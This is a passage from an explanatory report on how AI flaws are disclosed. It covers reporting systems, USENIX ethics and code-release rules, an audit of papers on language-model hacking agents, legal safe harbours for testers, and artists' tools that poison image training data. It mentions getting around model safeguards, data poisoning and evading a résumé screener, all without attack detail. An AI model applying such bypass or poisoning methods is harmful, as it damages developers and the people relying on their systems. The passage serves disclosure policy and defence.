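Even a researcher who wants to notify everyone may find it hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, or which one applied to a given flaw. The forms ranged from seven fields, for one of OpenAI's, to 53, for MITRE's ATLAS. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

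This matters most for flaws that affect many models at once. The organisations that receive reports don't share them by default, so whoever finds such a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each developer. A developer that gets no report may first learn of the flaw when the research is published.

Longpre and colleagues built an open-source system, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a reporter write one standard report and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can also download the report and send it privately. Each extra recipient is another place from which an unfixed attack could leak, so for a serious flaw it may be safer to start with the developers who can fix it and report it to public databases later.

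### What security conferences require

Academic conferences can influence disclosure because researchers want their papers accepted. Kohno and Acar (2026) report a review of all 1,154 papers published at four leading security conferences in 2024. The papers discussed ethics inconsistently, concentrating on ethics board approval, protecting human participants and responsible disclosure. They seldom weighed the harms of the research against its benefits.

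USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, has since changed its rules several times. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for 2025 introduced ethics guidelines and an open-science policy. Authors had to consider ethics thoroughly but could depart from the guidelines. USENIX made an ethics appendix compulsory for 2026, then relaxed that rule for 2027 in its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

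| Edition | Ethics | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | New guidelines, which authors need not follow exactly | Make results available or explain why not |
| 2026 | Compulsory appendix, normally analysing the effects on everyone with a stake in the work | Share at submission or explain why not |
| 2027 | Appendix strongly encouraged | Compulsory appendix; share or explain why not |

The policy on code makes exceptions for dangerous material. In 2026 authors could hold back an attack until defences were in place, and the 2027 rules accept "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold code. Authors can also request an embargo. A paper from the first 2027 reviewing cycle would normally appear soon after the final deadline of 14 January, but an embargo would delay it until the symposium opens on 11 August, giving a developer almost seven more months before publication.

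Under USENIX's 2027 rules, authors who withhold attack code must explain why in writing, while authors who release it are only encouraged to explain their decision. USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to concentrate on those with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and can ask for more information or reject a paper. But if authors who release code don't explain their decision, reviewers may have to recognise the risk without help from the people who know the attack best.

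In the 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences, including USENIX Security. All six could reject a paper over ethics, but only two required an ethics section in every paper. Three required authors to consider benefits and harms. None required every paper to discuss misuse specifically.

They also examined 54 papers, published from 2023 to 2026, on language-model agents that break into computer systems. These agents attack conventional systems, not models, but their authors face the same decisions about release:

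- 57% of the papers acknowledged that someone could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse.
- 91% described safeguards for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in isolation.
- 39% released their code, and another 11% printed attack prompts without the full code.
- 7% withheld the code for security reasons or limited access to it. The other 43% didn't mention release.

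Nine of the papers describe getting around a language model's safeguards, and none mentions telling the model's provider. Some researchers may have taken unreported precautions, and most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether the rules work. It does show that an ethics statement is poor evidence of restraint. Researchers can acknowledge a danger in one sentence, but to reduce it they may have to withhold code that would bring them more citations.

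### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a company's model without permission may break its terms of service or, in some countries, the law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing testers or closing their accounts, and it wasn't written with AI in mind. A researcher who makes a chatbot produce forbidden text usually hasn't broken into anything, so it is unclear how much of this work the policy covers.

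Longpre and colleagues discuss safe harbours, which are meant to protect people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. A useful safe harbour for AI would protect testers from account suspension as well as lawsuits, because automatic systems may suspend them for sending the inputs that the test requires. Individual permission is clearer where researchers can get it, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did from OpenAI. But it gives the developer a say in who tests its product, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

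Good intentions offer even less protection under strict liability, where a person can be guilty without intending any harm. A tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may commit an offence by saving the images as evidence or sending them to the developer. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the survey gave guidance on such material. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that a reporting form could lead people to distribute illegal images. Describing such an image without including it is safer for both the tester and the public.

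### Poisoning tools for artists

Limited release usually assumes that only a small group of professionals needs an attack tool. Vassilev and colleagues raise the harder case of open-source tools that let artists protect their copyright by altering images to poison models trained on them. They warn that these tools increase the risk of large-scale attacks on image training data and could do harm if used maliciously.

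Under NIST's taxonomy, altering images to damage a model trained on them is poisoning, whether or not the person doing it has a legitimate complaint. An artist alters only their own work, and the damage falls on a developer who used it without permission. A malicious user could spread altered images widely and damage a model whose developer had permission for all the images it meant to use. Many training sets are lists of links, which makes this easier because no single organisation controls all the linked images.

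The usual ways of limiting attack detail don't work well for a tool that artists use to protect their images by poisoning them. Publishing only a paper wouldn't help most artists, who couldn't build the tool from it, and restricting the tool to approved security researchers would exclude artists altogether. Waiting for a fix doesn't help either, because a method that removed the poison from every image would protect developers from malicious users but also leave artists unprotected.

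Vassilev and colleagues suggest cleaning the data, using cryptographic records of where it came from, and training in ways that tolerate some poison, but they say it is unclear how well these will work. Records of origin seem the fairest of the three, because a developer that kept them could leave out images it had no licence to use, which would avoid the artists' poison and respect their wishes. The developer would still be vulnerable to a supplier who lied about the source.

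### How to tell a defensive document from evasion guidance

A reader can check five things, none of which requires much technical knowledge.

| Check | Suggests a defensive document | Suggests evasion guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps an owner change, test or monitor a system | Helps the reader get something past a system |
| Specificity | Gives no more detail than the defensive task needs | Gives exact inputs or settings with no defensive use for them |
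| Novelty | Covers known attacks, or new ones that the developer has already heard about | Reveals a new attack without notice |
| Target | Concerns a general type of system, or one the author may test | Concerns a named system that someone else is running, without permission |
| Fix | Explains a repair or a way to limit the damage | Offers no remedy, or explains how to avoid one |

The stated purpose should count least because it is the easiest of the checks to fake. The level of detail doesn't by itself determine whether publication is justified. MITRE's plugins contain working attacks, but these were already known, and the plugins are meant for testing one's own systems. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues fully described a new attack on named commercial services, but only after notifying the companies, getting OpenAI's permission and waiting for changes to the services. The artists' tools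 do badly on specificity, target and fix, yet many people would still think them justified. The checks can identify the questions a publisher needs to answer, but not whether the answers are good enough.

For the résumé screener, a defensive guide might tell employers that rewording a résumé can change its score, describe how to measure this with their own test résumés, and recommend that a recruiter read applications near the cut-off. A web page listing phrases that work against a particular company's screener would help applicants evade it, even if the page were labelled "for educational purposes". A tester could still help that company by sending it the same list privately, describing the version tested and allowing time to make changes.
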